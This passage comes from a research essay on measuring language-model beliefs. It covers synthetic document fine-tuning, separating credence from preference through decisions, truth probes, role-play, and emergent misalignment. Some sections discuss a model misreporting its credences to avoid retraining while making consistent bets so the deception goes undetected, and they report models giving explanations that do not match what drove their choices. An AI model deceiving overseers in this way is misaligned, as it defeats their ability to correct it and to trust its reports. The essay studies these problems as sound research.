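But the documents in SDF aren't independent. They all come from one universe context, so an ideal reasoner who knew this would count them as little more than a single report. If warned that the report was fabricated, the reasoner should give it no weight, because someone could fabricate it just as easily if the claim were false. The original Llama model rated most sets of documents as highly synthetic when asked, yet training on them still changed its answers. Whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none at all made little difference. However, earlier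 work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that models can learn to give more weight to sources that seem reliable.

Whether fine-tuning instills a claim therefore seems to depend on how often and how consistently the text asserts it, and on how well it fits what the model already knows, but hardly at all on whether the text is trustworthy. The result can still be a belief. People also come to believe things through repetition, and we call these beliefs if they guide reasoning and are revised in response to good evidence. The SDF models' less egregious claims often met both conditions, since the models applied them in new tasks and accepted them less often after reading a detailed account of the truth. That account worked because it was in the context, where models can consider a source's reliability. If it had been another training document, its effect would probably have depended on how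 many others agreed with it.

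## Can a model's choices show what it believes apart from what it wants?

A model might warn someone about a poisonous mushroom because it believes the mushroom is poisonous, or just because it is cautious. This is an example of the identification problem, in which different pairs of beliefs and preferences can produce the same choices.

The problem is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a model decides whether to recommend a medical test. Let *p* be its credence that the patient has the disease, and let *r* be the cost of a missed case divided by the cost of a false alarm, which here means testing someone healthy. If a false alarm costs 1, the expected cost of not testing is *r* × *p* and the expected cost of testing is 1 − *p*. A model that minimises expected cost therefore recommends the test when

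*r* × *p* / (1 − *p*) > 1

The fraction *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of disease. Model A has credence 0.2 and treats a missed case as six times as bad as a false alarm, while model B has credence 0.6 and treats the two errors as equally bad. Both get a total of 1.5, so both recommend the test. We could try to separate them by telling each model to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm:

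| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in disease | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Its own value of *r* | 6 | 1 |
| Total without instructions | 1.5, so it tests | 1.5, so it tests |
| Total if it adopts *r* = 2 | 0.5, so it doesn't test | 3, so it tests |
| Total if it multiplies the instructed *r* by its own | 3, so it tests | 3, so it tests |

The instruction works if both models adopt it. But if model A internally multiplies every instructed ratio by 6, its total is always 6 × *r* × 0.25, or 1.5*r*. Model B's total is also 1.5*r*, so no choice of *r* will separate them.

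A model's choices can still show how its beliefs about two cases compare. Suppose it starts recommending the test at *r* = 2/3 for one patient and at *r* = 1/3 for another. If its private multiplier is the same for both, it gives the second patient twice the odds of disease. These choices don't show how likely the model thinks it is that either patient is ill. To find that out, we need an anchor, a further fact or assumption that fixes the scale.

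### Ramsey's coin

In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", the philosopher Frank Ramsey wanted to measure how strongly people believe things. He thought the strength of a belief lay in how far a person would act on it, and that people couldn't measure it by examining their feelings, since "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted". But how a person acts also depends on what she wants, so Ramsey proposed a way to separate belief from desire.

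*Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley, 2004) reconstructs Ramsey's solution, which starts from an "ethically neutral" proposition. This is a claim whose truth makes no difference in itself to the person, and the term has nothing to do with morality. Bradley's example is a dust storm on Mars, and the usual example is a coin landing heads.

The first step is to find a neutral proposition that the person believes to degree one half. Suppose she prefers sun to snow, and we offer her two prospects:

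- sun if the coin lands heads, snow if it lands tails
- snow if the coin lands heads, sun if it lands tails

If she thought heads more likely than tails, she would prefer the first. If she is indifferent, then, writing *b* for her credence in heads and U for utility,

*b* × U(sun) + (1 − *b*) × U(snow) = *b* × U(snow) + (1 − *b*) × U(sun)

This simplifies to (2*b* − 1) × (U(sun) − U(snow)) = 0. She isn't indifferent between sun and snow, so *b* must be 1/2, however much she prefers sun.

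The second step uses the coin to measure her preferences. We give sun a utility of 1 and snow a utility of 0, and look for an outcome she likes exactly as much as a coin toss between them. That outcome has a utility of 0.5. We can make the scale as fine as we like by finding further midpoints in the same way.

The third step measures her other beliefs. Suppose she is indifferent between a certain outcome *Z* and the prospect of getting *X* if some claim *P* is true and *Y* if it is false. Then her credence in *P* is

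(U(*Z*) − U(*Y*)) / (U(*X*) − U(*Y*))

If *X* is worth 1, *Y* is worth 0 and *Z* is worth 0.2, her credence is 0.2. *P* doesn't have to be neutral at this stage. But if *P* would itself be good or bad for her, as a disease would be, the outcomes have to include something that offsets it.

We could tell our two models apart by offering each a choice between a certain false alarm and a coin toss that leads to a missed case on heads and no error on tails. For model A, the toss has an expected loss of 0.5 × 6 = 3, so it should prefer the false alarm. For model B, the expected loss is only 0.5, so it should prefer the toss. The patient's health doesn't affect either option, so the difference must come from how the models weigh the errors.

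Ramsey's method assumes that people choose what has the best expected consequences given their beliefs, which he called only "a useful approximation to the truth". Applying it to a language model takes two more assumptions. One is that the coin is neutral. A model might favour whichever option we list first, for example, so we would have to swap the order to check. The other is that the model weighs errors the same way for coins as for patients. If model A multiplied by 6 only for patients, we couldn't detect that using the coin.

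### Why the simplest explanation isn't enough

Choosing the simplest pair of beliefs and preferences that fits the behaviour may not remove the need for an anchor. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that simplicity is not enough for a closely related task, inferring an irrational agent's preferences from its behaviour. They consider an AI system that watches a person and tries to work out what she wants, but their argument applies to other agents too.

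They describe the agent's behaviour as a policy, which specifies what it does in every situation. They explain the policy with a reward function, which scores actions in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's reasoning and biases. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the policy.

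Three odd explanations would therefore fit our screening model perfectly:

- It wants nothing, and its planner simply produces the recommendations it makes.
- It wants to make exactly the recommendations it makes, and succeeds every time.
- It wants to avoid making those recommendations, and always does the worst thing by its own standards.

More observations won't rule these out, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

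Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. The complexity of an explanation here is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation of the policy is enough to work out the policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the three odd explanations consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code, so each is about as simple as an explanation can be.

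A sensible explanation probably needs a longer program, because it also has to specify which choices are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people were willing to pay for goods. An account of what those people wanted would have to include the size of this bias, which seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible explanations need longer programs. But they also show, without relying on this conjecture, that reversing both the reward function and the planner produces the same policy with a program of almost the same length. We therefore can't even use simplicity to determine whether the screening model is trying to catch disease or miss it.

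The argument applies to beliefs only indirectly. Armstrong and Mindermann treat the environment as known and don't represent the agent's beliefs separately. They count false beliefs among the planner's defects, along with forgetfulness and limited planning. If behaviour and simplicity can't identify the planner, they can't identify the beliefs inside it. But the beliefs may be easier to find once we make some assumptions about the planner, which Armstrong and Mindermann think we need anyway. They call these "normative assumptions" because they concern what counts as a sensible want or a reasonable decision. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want.

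For the screening model, two assumptions rule out all three odd explanations. The first is that the model tends to choose the option it expects to be better, and that its beliefs affect which option that is. The second is that its preferences concern only what it recommends and whether the patient is ill, so it can't simply prefer to say "test" to this patient and "don't test" to the next. But models A and B satisfy both assumptions and still make the same choices.

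### Checking a reported credence against decisions

A researcher can also ask the model for its credence and check whether the answer fits its decisions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) worked out what "fits" should mean under only the two assumptions above. They allow the model's choices to be partly random and assume nothing about how bad the model considers each error. Their test has two conditions.

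The first is sufficiency, which means that the model's reported credence contains everything its decisions reveal about the outcome. Sufficiency fails if, among patients to whom the model gives a 20% chance of disease, the ones it recommends for testing turn out to be ill more often than the others. In that case, the model used information in its decisions that it left out of its reports.

The second is monotonicity. With two options, this means that a higher reported credence in disease never makes the model less likely to recommend the test. With more options, a rise in one may come at the expense of another, so the condition is more complicated. Let *q*ₐ(*p*) be the probability that the model chooses option *a* when it reports credence *p*, and let *d*ₐ be how much better that option is if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy. Then the sum

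Σ *q*ₐ(*p*) × *d*ₐ

must not fall as *p* rises. The researchers don't know the values of *d*ₐ, so they check whether any values would work.

A model that reported random numbers and made random decisions would satisfy sufficiency, so we need both conditions. Yamin and colleagues proved that if both hold, a roughly rational agent that really held the reported credences could have produced the same data. No stricter test is possible using only the model's reports, its decisions and the outcomes, unless we make further assumptions about what the model wants.

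The test covered four diagnostic tasks, on heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. The models were GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. For each patient, a model reported a probability in one conversation and chose in another whether to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. Keeping the two answers separate is harder with people, because stating a probability can affect what a person does next.

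All 16 combinations of model and task failed a statistical test of sufficiency, but the failures were often small. The researchers trained one program to predict the true diagnosis from the reported probability, and another to predict it from both the probability and the model's decision. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with more reasoning and 15.2% for Llama. The models did better on monotonicity, which nine combinations clearly satisfied and only one, Llama on fever, clearly violated.

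The reported probabilities were less consistent with one another. A model's probability that a patient is ill should equal the average of the probabilities it would give after learning the answer to a further question about the patient, weighted by how likely each answer is. The models often broke this rule, including those whose reports fitted their decisions well, but an inconsistent belief can still guide action.

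### Sixteen questions about one case

Smolin and Wilder tested whether one credence could explain many different answers about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and considered whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and considered whether a particular player was one. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would produce the higher average result.

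Each model answered 16 questions about every case. Three asked how likely something was, as a number, on a five-point scale and as a choice between ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 presented four sets of stakes in three ways. For example, the researchers told the model

- to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%,
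- that missing a case cost four times as much as a false alarm, or
- that a bet would win four points if the patient had the disease and lose one point otherwise.

These should all lead to the same decision. The condition for testing, *r* × *p* > 1 − *p*, can be rewritten as *p* > 1 / (*r* + 1), so the matching threshold is

*t* = 1 / (*r* + 1)

When *r* is 4, the threshold *t* is 20%. Smolin and Wilder also used *r* values of 2, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 10% and 5%.

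Their statistical model gives each case a hidden credence *z* between 0 and 1. It assumes that once we know *z*, one answer about the case tells us nothing more about the others. For each yes-or-no question,

log-odds of answering yes = α + β × log-odds of *z*

The log-odds of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. The numbers α and β are fixed for each question, and β must be positive, so a higher credence always makes "yes" more likely. When the log-odds of *z* equals −α/β, the model is equally likely to answer yes or no, and this value of *z* is its fitted threshold. The probability that the model states when asked can vary between attempts, but Smolin and Wilder assume that it equals *z* on average.

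Without restrictions like these, the experiment would show very little. A single number with enough decimal places could encode all 16 answers, so some function of *z* would fit any behaviour.

The researchers fitted α and β on some of the cases. For each new case, they estimated *z* from the three probability questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then estimated *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers. They measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions ranked correctly. Guessing gives 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and those for weaker models scored much lower. Allowing two hidden numbers per case, or a more flexible relationship between *z* and the answers, didn't improve the predictions.

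A model might do this well by learning a separate habit for each kind of question, with all the habits responding to the same features of a case. To test this, Smolin and Wilder fitted the statistical model without one of the three ways of presenting the stakes, then predicted the decisions made under that presentation. They did the same with whole domains. The predictions became much worse for weaker language models but remained accurate for the most capable ones, which makes separate habits a less plausible explanation in their case.

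The reported probability alone was nearly as useful as all the other answers together. For the best models, it accounted for more than 90% of the predictive success above chance. This suggests that researchers can often learn a capable model's credence for decisions like these just by asking, if the model has no reason to misreport it.

### When equivalent questions get different answers

Weaker models often gave different answers to questions that should have been equivalent. They tended to need a higher credence to accept a bet than to take the same risk when it was worded differently. These framing effects mostly disappeared in the strongest models.

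A model may have a credence even if its choices show a framing effect. A person may think that a horse has a 60% chance of winning and still refuse a favourable bet because she dislikes gambling. Smolin and Wilder suggest that a weaker model may use the same credence in all its answers but convert it into decisions differently depending on the wording. In their statistical model, a general reluctance to bet changes α for the betting questions but doesn't change *z*.

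A model's credence can also shift as it reasons. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment with separate continuations, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each produced five pieces of reasoning per case, for 30 cases in each domain, and gave five probabilities after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them.

Suppose model B reasons its way to a credence of 0.6 in one conversation and 0.3 in another. If we take its probability from the first and its decision from the second, we may wrongly conclude that it dislikes false alarms, when its credence was simply lower in the second conversation. Smolin and Wilder found that answers given after the same reasoning usually predicted one another better than answers given after different reasoning, sometimes much better. An experimenter can avoid some of this confusion by letting the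 model reason once and asking all the questions from that point.

### What if the model misreports its credence?

In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, the model's own reports set the scale of *z*. Suppose that model B has a credence of 0.6 that a patient has the disease, which gives odds of 1.5, but it understates every patient's odds by a factor of six. It reports odds of 0.25, or a probability of 0.2, but still makes its decisions using its real credence.

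The researchers would set *z* to about 0.2 for this patient, and their predictions would be as accurate as if the language model had been honest. The log-odds of the real credence is always the log-odds of *z* plus log 6, so fitting the statistical model would add β × log 6 to each α. If the language model would pass Yamin and colleagues' two tests with honest reports, it would also pass them with these false ones, because the false reports put the patients in the same order and contain the same information.

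The misreporting would show up only in the fitted thresholds. If the researchers told the model to screen patients with at least a 33.3% chance of disease, it would seem to start screening at 7.7%, because dividing odds of 1/2 by 6 gives odds of 1/12, or 7.7%. But if they told it that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, an honest model that privately multiplied that ratio by 6 would also start at 7.7%. So misreporting can make model B look like model A.

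Comparing the three ways of presenting the stakes can help distinguish a preference from misreporting. The instruction to screen at 33.3% doesn't mention costs, so a model with an unusually strong preference for avoiding missed cases could still follow it exactly. If the fitted threshold is too low only when the instructions mention costs, a preference is the likely explanation. If it is too low by the same factor in all three versions, misreporting is more likely. This comparison isn't conclusive, because a model with a strong preference for screening people might also ignore a stated threshold.

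Of the three models whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder plotted, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the instructed thresholds. This counts against a large and constant understatement, at least if the model was making its decisions sincerely. But a model could choose a false credence for each case and act on it in all 16 answers, which would then match those of a model that actually had that credence. Comparing its reports with the real rate of disease wouldn't reveal the deception either, because an honest model can also be wrong. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out deliberate deception by a sophisticated enough model.

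A model that misreports only some cases is easier to catch. Suppose it reports a 20% chance of illness for each patient in a group, but its actual estimate for the smokers among them is 60%, and it recommends testing only the smokers. If it is right about the smokers, the patients it tests will be ill more often than others with the same reported probability. Sufficiency then fails, which shows that the report left something out.

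### Do models adopt the stakes they are given?

Telling a model to use *r* = 2 separates models A and B only if they follow the instruction closely enough, but they don't have to follow it perfectly. Model A will stop recommending the test once its effective ratio falls below 4, since 4 × 0.25 = 1, so the instruction only has to lower that ratio from 6 to just under 4.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, measured how far a model's costs move when it is told which costs to use. They used the same four models and similar diagnostic tasks, and estimated each model's costs from its choices and reported probabilities before and after the instruction. The costs usually moved in the right direction, but some stopped short of the target and others went past it. GPT-5's costs moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with more reasoning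 and 25% with less.

The models also described their own costs badly. When the researchers combined a model's reported probabilities with its stated costs, the result matched 24% to 58% of its decisions. When they used costs estimated from its choices instead, the result matched 61% to 82%. The estimated costs had an advantage because the researchers had fitted them to the decisions, but the stated costs still did poorly. Capable models therefore seem to report their credences better than their preferences, which is some reason to use the reported credence as the anchor.

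The estimates depend on the reported probabilities, so the researchers tested the effect of small errors in them. Random errors of about 10% changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5%. Errors in a consistent direction are more serious. If a model understated every patient's odds by a factor of six, the researchers could easily mistake this for a much stronger dislike of missed cases.

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether they could change a model's beliefs and preferences separately. They predicted how much each instruction would improve the model's decisions if it changed only the one it targeted. For instructions about how heavily to weigh different errors, the predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvements. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used the weighting the model had adopted instead of the one in the instruction. These instructions thus seem to work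 mainly by changing how the model weighs errors, even if they don't change it by the right amount.

When the researchers gave the model the correct probability of disease, the predictions failed, with a correlation of −0.26. They should again have been roughly right if the probability had changed only the model's credence. The correlation rose to 0.75 only when the researchers also allowed the model's apparent weighting of outcomes to change. With a probability in the prompt, the models deferred less often, as if they had become more averse to deferring. Perhaps they treated the number as a sign that the user expected a decision. Whatever the reason, an experimenter who changes what a model believes can't assume that it will still weigh outcomes the same way.

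### The reasons that models give

We could also ask a model why it made a choice. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) compared the reasons models gave with the features that best explained their choices. Each model saw two options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option was better than the other in at least one respect. The model had to choose the one that would help patients most over five years and name the attribute that mattered most.

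Freedman and Toni used part of the data to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute. An attribute's contribution to a choice is its weight multiplied by the difference between the two options' ratings. Suppose a model gives efficacy a weight of 1.2 and safety 0.8. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and drug B is two levels better on safety, efficacy contributes 1.2 in favour of A and safety contributes 1.6 in favour of B. The model should choose B because of safety, although it generally gives efficacy more weight.

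Across four families of models and three kinds of decision, these weights predicted 80.4% of choices in new problems. But the attribute the model named had the largest contribution only 61.0% of the time. Mismatches occurred in 42% of cases where the two largest contributions were closest, compared with 11% where they were furthest apart.

The researchers then looked at 314 cases in which the two differed and removed one attribute at a time. Removing the attribute with the largest estimated contribution changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the one the model had named changed it in only 36.0%. The estimates were therefore better than the model's explanation at identifying what had driven the choice. The explanations weren't arbitrary, though. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models almost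 never named the irrelevant one.

This experiment doesn't separate beliefs from preferences. A model may give safety a large weight because it cares about avoiding harm, or because it believes that a safe drug will do the most for patients over five years. Freedman and Toni call what they found "superficial belief", but the weights would fit either explanation. To separate them, we could tell the model how much each attribute affects patients and see whether the weights change. But as with the probabilities of disease, this information might also affect what the model seems to care about.

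### Bets that no one can pay

Economists often measure people's beliefs by paying them. In one method, a person states a credence *x* in some claim and receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it is false. If her real credence is 0.6, she expects to receive $0.76 for saying 0.6 but $0.60 for saying 0.2. A person who wants to earn as much as possible on average does best by stating her real credence, whatever it is.

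Herrmann and Levinstein object that we can't pay a language model, so it has no such reason to be honest. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues told models that their probabilities would be scored in a similar way. This changed GPT-5's and DeepSeek-R1's answers no more than repeating the question did. The models may already have been reporting their credences honestly, or the score may have given them no incentive.

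Smolin and Wilder ask a model whether it would recommend accepting a bet, so it can answer by working out what would be good for someone who wants points, even if it doesn't want them itself. A doctor can similarly recommend a treatment that suits her patient's priorities even if she would choose something else for herself. Their experiment does require the model to try to answer the question properly, using the stakes in the prompt and its real credence.

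That assumption seems reasonable for an ordinary assistant asked about kidney disease. It is much less safe for a model that may have a reason to mislead us, such as one that expects developers to retrain it if it answers honestly. Such a model could report a false credence and make every hypothetical bet to match without losing anything, whereas a person who did this with real bets would lose money. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an anchor in the model's activations.

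## Can beliefs be read from a model's internal activity?

If a model reports false credences and makes every bet to match them, its answers may not reveal what it believes, but its activations might. Suppose a model says cakes bake at 450°F but believes they bake at 350°F. If it can still use 350°F when it needs to, it must represent that temperature as correct somewhere. Researchers look for such representations with truth probes, which are linear probes trained on true and false statements.

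Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*) fitted typical probes to 800 true and 800 false statements. They used Llama 3.3 70B's activations at the last token of each statement, where the model has processed the whole sentence. They tried many layers and kept those where the probe did well on kinds of statement it hadn't been fitted to. A statement's score is *w* · *h* + *b*, before σ turns it into a probability.

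A high score shows only that the activations resemble those for the true statements in the training set, which can happen for reasons other than belief.

### What else could a high score mean?

Four alternatives are especially hard to exclude:

- **Likelihood.** Cookbooks contain "cakes bake at 350°F" more often than "cakes bake at 450°F", so the probe may measure how expected a sentence is.
- **Coherence with the context.** After a page of recipes that all use 450°F, a sentence with 450°F fits what came before.
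- **What a speaker would say.** A model learns to predict writers, so it may represent whether the author of a passage, or most educated people, would assert the sentence.
- **Approval.** Post-training rewards accurate answers, so the model may represent true sentences as good things to say.

An experiment with a very small model helps explain why truth is hard to separate from what a speaker would say. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes training the model on passages that each contain two factual statements. In one version, both statements were correct in about 80% of passages and both were wrong in the rest. Tracking whether the first statement is correct therefore helps a model predict the second, and training produced a direction in the activations that tracked this, even though the training data didn't label statements as true or false.

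Larger models learn from writers who vary in reliability, so we might expect them to develop truth directions for the same reason. But in the small model, "this claim is true" and "this writer is reliable" are effectively the same signal, so we could not tell which of the two a probe had detected.

### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

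Accuracy means that the probe classifies most statements correctly on subjects where the model should have mostly true beliefs. It is required because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. If the test includes popular misconceptions, which can be very common in text, accuracy is also evidence that the probe isn't just tracking how likely a statement is to appear. But researchers can only test accuracy on settled facts, where true statements also share other properties, such as being accepted by scientists or easy to check online, and the probe could be tracking one of those instead.

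Coherence means that the representation is consistent with logic and meaning. The credences in a claim and its denial should add to 1, and rewording a claim shouldn't change the result. The method should also work on combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Likelihood does badly by this criterion because a clumsy paraphrase of a true sentence is still improbable text. But a speaker's opinions can be coherent too, so the criterion doesn't exclude a representation of what most Westerners believe.

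Uniformity means that the same way of decoding the activations works for cities, numbers, baking and every other subject. It excludes cues that work only within one subject, such as an association between certain cities and certain countries. It would also let us apply a probe to questions whose answers we don't know.

Use means that the model relies on the representation to produce its output, which excludes information that a probe can extract but that doesn't affect the output. As with Othello-GPT, researchers can test for use by editing the activations and seeing how the model's answers change. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that the change researchers should expect depends on what the model is trying to do, because true beliefs help both an honest model and a deceptive one but lead them to different answers.

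Two of the alternatives, approval and coherence with the context, could satisfy all four criteria. In the case of approval, a model could represent true sentences as good things to say, do this accurately and coherently on every subject, and use that representation to choose its answers. Coherence with the context is not ruled out either, because the usual tests present statements in isolation. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a belief should be over a conversation.

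The early probes failed for simpler reasons. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that classified more than 80% of common facts correctly, but none of the statements they used contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after they trained the probes on other negated sentences. A method by Burns and colleagues that relied on coherence instead of labels was also fragile.

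Part of the trouble may have been that researchers were looking for a single direction. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities could differ between positive and negative phrasings. Bürger and colleagues later found a representation of truth that covers both phrasings but occupies several dimensions. Vicidomini (2026) takes their work as a starting point in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*.

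More recent results are better. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four criteria in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They applied probes to the activations that pass between layers and to single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In large models, the probes were accurate, and steering the activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. The results were most encouraging for individual heads.

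This is good evidence that large models represent something close to truth and use it. The moderate coherence is a weakness, though, because coherence is the main feature that distinguishes a credence from the likelihood of a sentence.

### When the context changes

A probe may also stop working when the same statement appears in a different setting. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their original probe on plain sentences but needed to use it on sentences inside a chat. To check that it still worked there, they measured how often it scored a true statement higher than a false one. It did so 92% of the time at layer 56 of Llama, but at layers 24 to 30 the chat format reduced this to about half the time, no better than chance.

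Lampinen and colleagues found that features which seem to represent factuality reorganise during a conversation to fit the role the model is playing (described in Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*). A probe that works at the start of a conversation may therefore measure something else by the end.

Good recipes in the context should change the model's credence about baking, which should change the probe's score. But an instruction to play a compulsive liar is not evidence about baking. If it changes the score, either the probe is measuring something other than belief, or the belief belongs to the character, which is one of the candidates for what holds a belief.

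Statements unlike those in a probe's training set raise a similar problem. Researchers usually fit probes to plain facts, such as which language people speak in a city, and then apply them to speculative or old-fashioned claims. A low score for such a claim could mean that the model represents it as false, or that the probe doesn't capture how the model represents claims of that kind.

### What a model represents while playing Darwin

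Researchers can use role-play to separate what a model says from what it represents as true. A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 will say that light waves travel through an invisible substance called the luminiferous aether, as many educated Victorians believed. Sturgeon and colleagues asked whether the model's internal representation of truth changes along with its words.

The experiment's 15 characters were ten historical figures, such as Darwin and Marie Curie, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, 240 false claims were generated on matched topics, 120 that the character would have accepted and 120 that the character would have rejected. All of these claims are false today, so a probe that tracks only truth should score both sets alike. If it instead tracks what the current speaker would say, it should score the accepted claims much higher once the model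 is in character.

The researchers put Llama into character by giving it instructions, showing it up to 32 biographical questions and answers, or fine-tuning it on 300 answers in the character's voice. They also used a more intensive method called Open Character Training, which starts from a short description of the character's voice and worldview. It trains the model to favour answers that fit the description over its own out-of-character answers, then trains it on the character's reflections about itself.

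Raw probe scores are hard to compare between models, so the researchers converted them to a common scale:

calibrated score = (*s* − *F*) / (*T* − *F*)

Here *s* is a claim's raw score, and *F* and *T* are the average raw scores for statements known to be false and true. A claim that scores like a typical falsehood gets a calibrated score of 0, and one that scores like a typical truth gets 1. If *F* is −3 and *T* is 5, a claim with a raw score of −1 gets 0.25. The lift is how much a claim's calibrated score rises after training.

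Fine-tuning can also rotate the truth direction, and the old probe would then no longer match it. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on each fine-tuned model and measured the cosine similarity between the old and new probes, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. After ordinary fine-tuning on a character, the similarity was about 0.97 at layer 30, so the direction had barely moved there.

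When the fine-tuned models were asked who they were, 98.4% of their answers fitted the character. But the false claims that the character would have accepted moved only 0.05 towards the true region, to 0.43, compared with 0.86 for claims that are true today and that the character would also have accepted.

If these claims rose by 0.05 to reach 0.43, they started at about 0.38, well above a typical falsehood. They are plausible, and many old books state them as fact, so the probe may partly be measuring likelihood. The original model may also partly believe them. The small rise is more informative than the starting point, because a claim's plausibility hardly changes when the model takes on a character.

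The models' behaviour supported the same conclusion. The researchers wrote a false claim into the model's side of the conversation and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The fine-tuned models defended only 14.2% of the false claims that their character would have accepted. When a later question depended on the claim, their answers were consistent with it 34.5% of the time.

The models seem to have been more willing to defend claims that the original model also treated as true. They defended 64.9% of the true claims their characters would have accepted, so politeness alone doesn't explain the low figure. Dropping the role doesn't fully explain it either, because the models often withdrew a claim while staying in character.

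Sturgeon and colleagues also tested directly whether their truth probe was detecting what the character would say. They trained another probe to separate false claims a character would accept from those the character would reject, and it was right 95.2% of the time. Its direction had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth direction, which is no closer than two random directions would typically be. The model's activations therefore distinguish the two kinds of claim, but the truth probe barely uses that distinction.

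This is strong evidence that the truth probe does not read what these particular characters would say, but weaker evidence about speakers in general. A well-informed modern writer would be right about nearly every statement in the training set, so the probe could be reading such a writer's opinions rather than the truth. The second probe may also have relied on differences in subject or style between superseded science and claims that were already absurd at the time.

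Role-play lowered the truth probe's scores for every kind of statement, but least for the false claims that the character would have accepted. In Llama, part of this effect appeared even when the biographical facts came from other people's lives, so a general historical setting seems to contribute. The scores also helped to predict which claims a fine-tuned model would defend. It defended about 27% of claims that scored one standard deviation above average and 7% of those that scored one standard deviation below.

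### Training that goes deeper than a role

Open Character Training produced much more commitment. The Llama models defended 62.3% of the false claims their characters would have accepted and reasoned consistently with them 70.1% of the time. They also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. Someone who saw only this behaviour might conclude that the models had adopted their characters' views of the world.

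The probe showed a smaller change, and its size depends on how we measure it. The researchers compared the lift for false claims the character would have accepted with the lift for false claims it would have rejected. At layer 56, the difference was +0.201 after Open Character Training and −0.029 after ordinary fine-tuning. At layer 30, it was +0.124 after Open Character Training. These figures are differences between two sets of claims, while the +0.05 is the change in one set from before to after training, so they aren't directly comparable.

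When the researchers used the original probe and its original scale at layer 56, the difference after Open Character Training shrank to +0.04. When they kept the original direction but recalculated the averages for true and false statements, it grew to +0.39. The difference was positive each time, so the training probably changed what the model represents as true. But the size of the change is unclear from these results, and a single probe score from a heavily retrained model isn't very reliable.

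Sturgeon and colleagues compared role-play with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated ways. After they trained Llama on bad medical advice, about 6% of its answers to open-ended questions were misaligned. They tested it on 13 categories of statement, from denials of atrocities to facts about capital cities.

False statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible for them moved 0.28 towards the true region, although the training examples were about medicine. Ordinary false statements moved only about 0.01. The truth direction also rotated considerably, and the old and new probes had a cosine similarity of 0.58. Retraining the probe didn't cause the shift, because the original probe showed an even larger one. The amount of training doesn't explain it either, because a model trained on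 the same number of answers in the voice of Ada Lovelace changed less and defended far fewer claims.

The model defended 56% of its false claims and reasoned consistently with 82% of them. These figures don't confirm that it had come to believe falsehoods about history, because they cover all 13 categories and the rates were high even for harmless falsehoods such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany". The categories with the largest lifts were not reliably the ones the model defended most.

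The model also defended false statements more often than true ones, 56% to 35%, whereas the original model defended true ones more often. A tendency to stand by bad answers, which is closer to a preference, would explain why the model defends a mistake about Paris, but a belief in atrocity denial wouldn't. The model's behaviour and the probe's results may therefore reflect different effects of the same training.

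A change in preference could also explain the probe result. A sentence that calls a dictator a great leader expresses approval as well as making a claim about history, so a model whose attitudes have changed might represent it more favourably without revising any historical fact. Denying an atrocity is a plainer factual claim, and those statements moved by 0.29 on the probe. But if the truth probe partly measures approval, even that shift could reflect a change in what the model favours. To find out, we would need to know how models represent their preferences.

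### Where a model represents what it prefers

Gilg and colleagues looked for preferences much as others look for beliefs. They gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B a series of paired tasks, such as a mathematics problem and a story to write, and recorded which task the model chose. They estimated a utility for each task from many such choices, then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the model's activations while it read the task.

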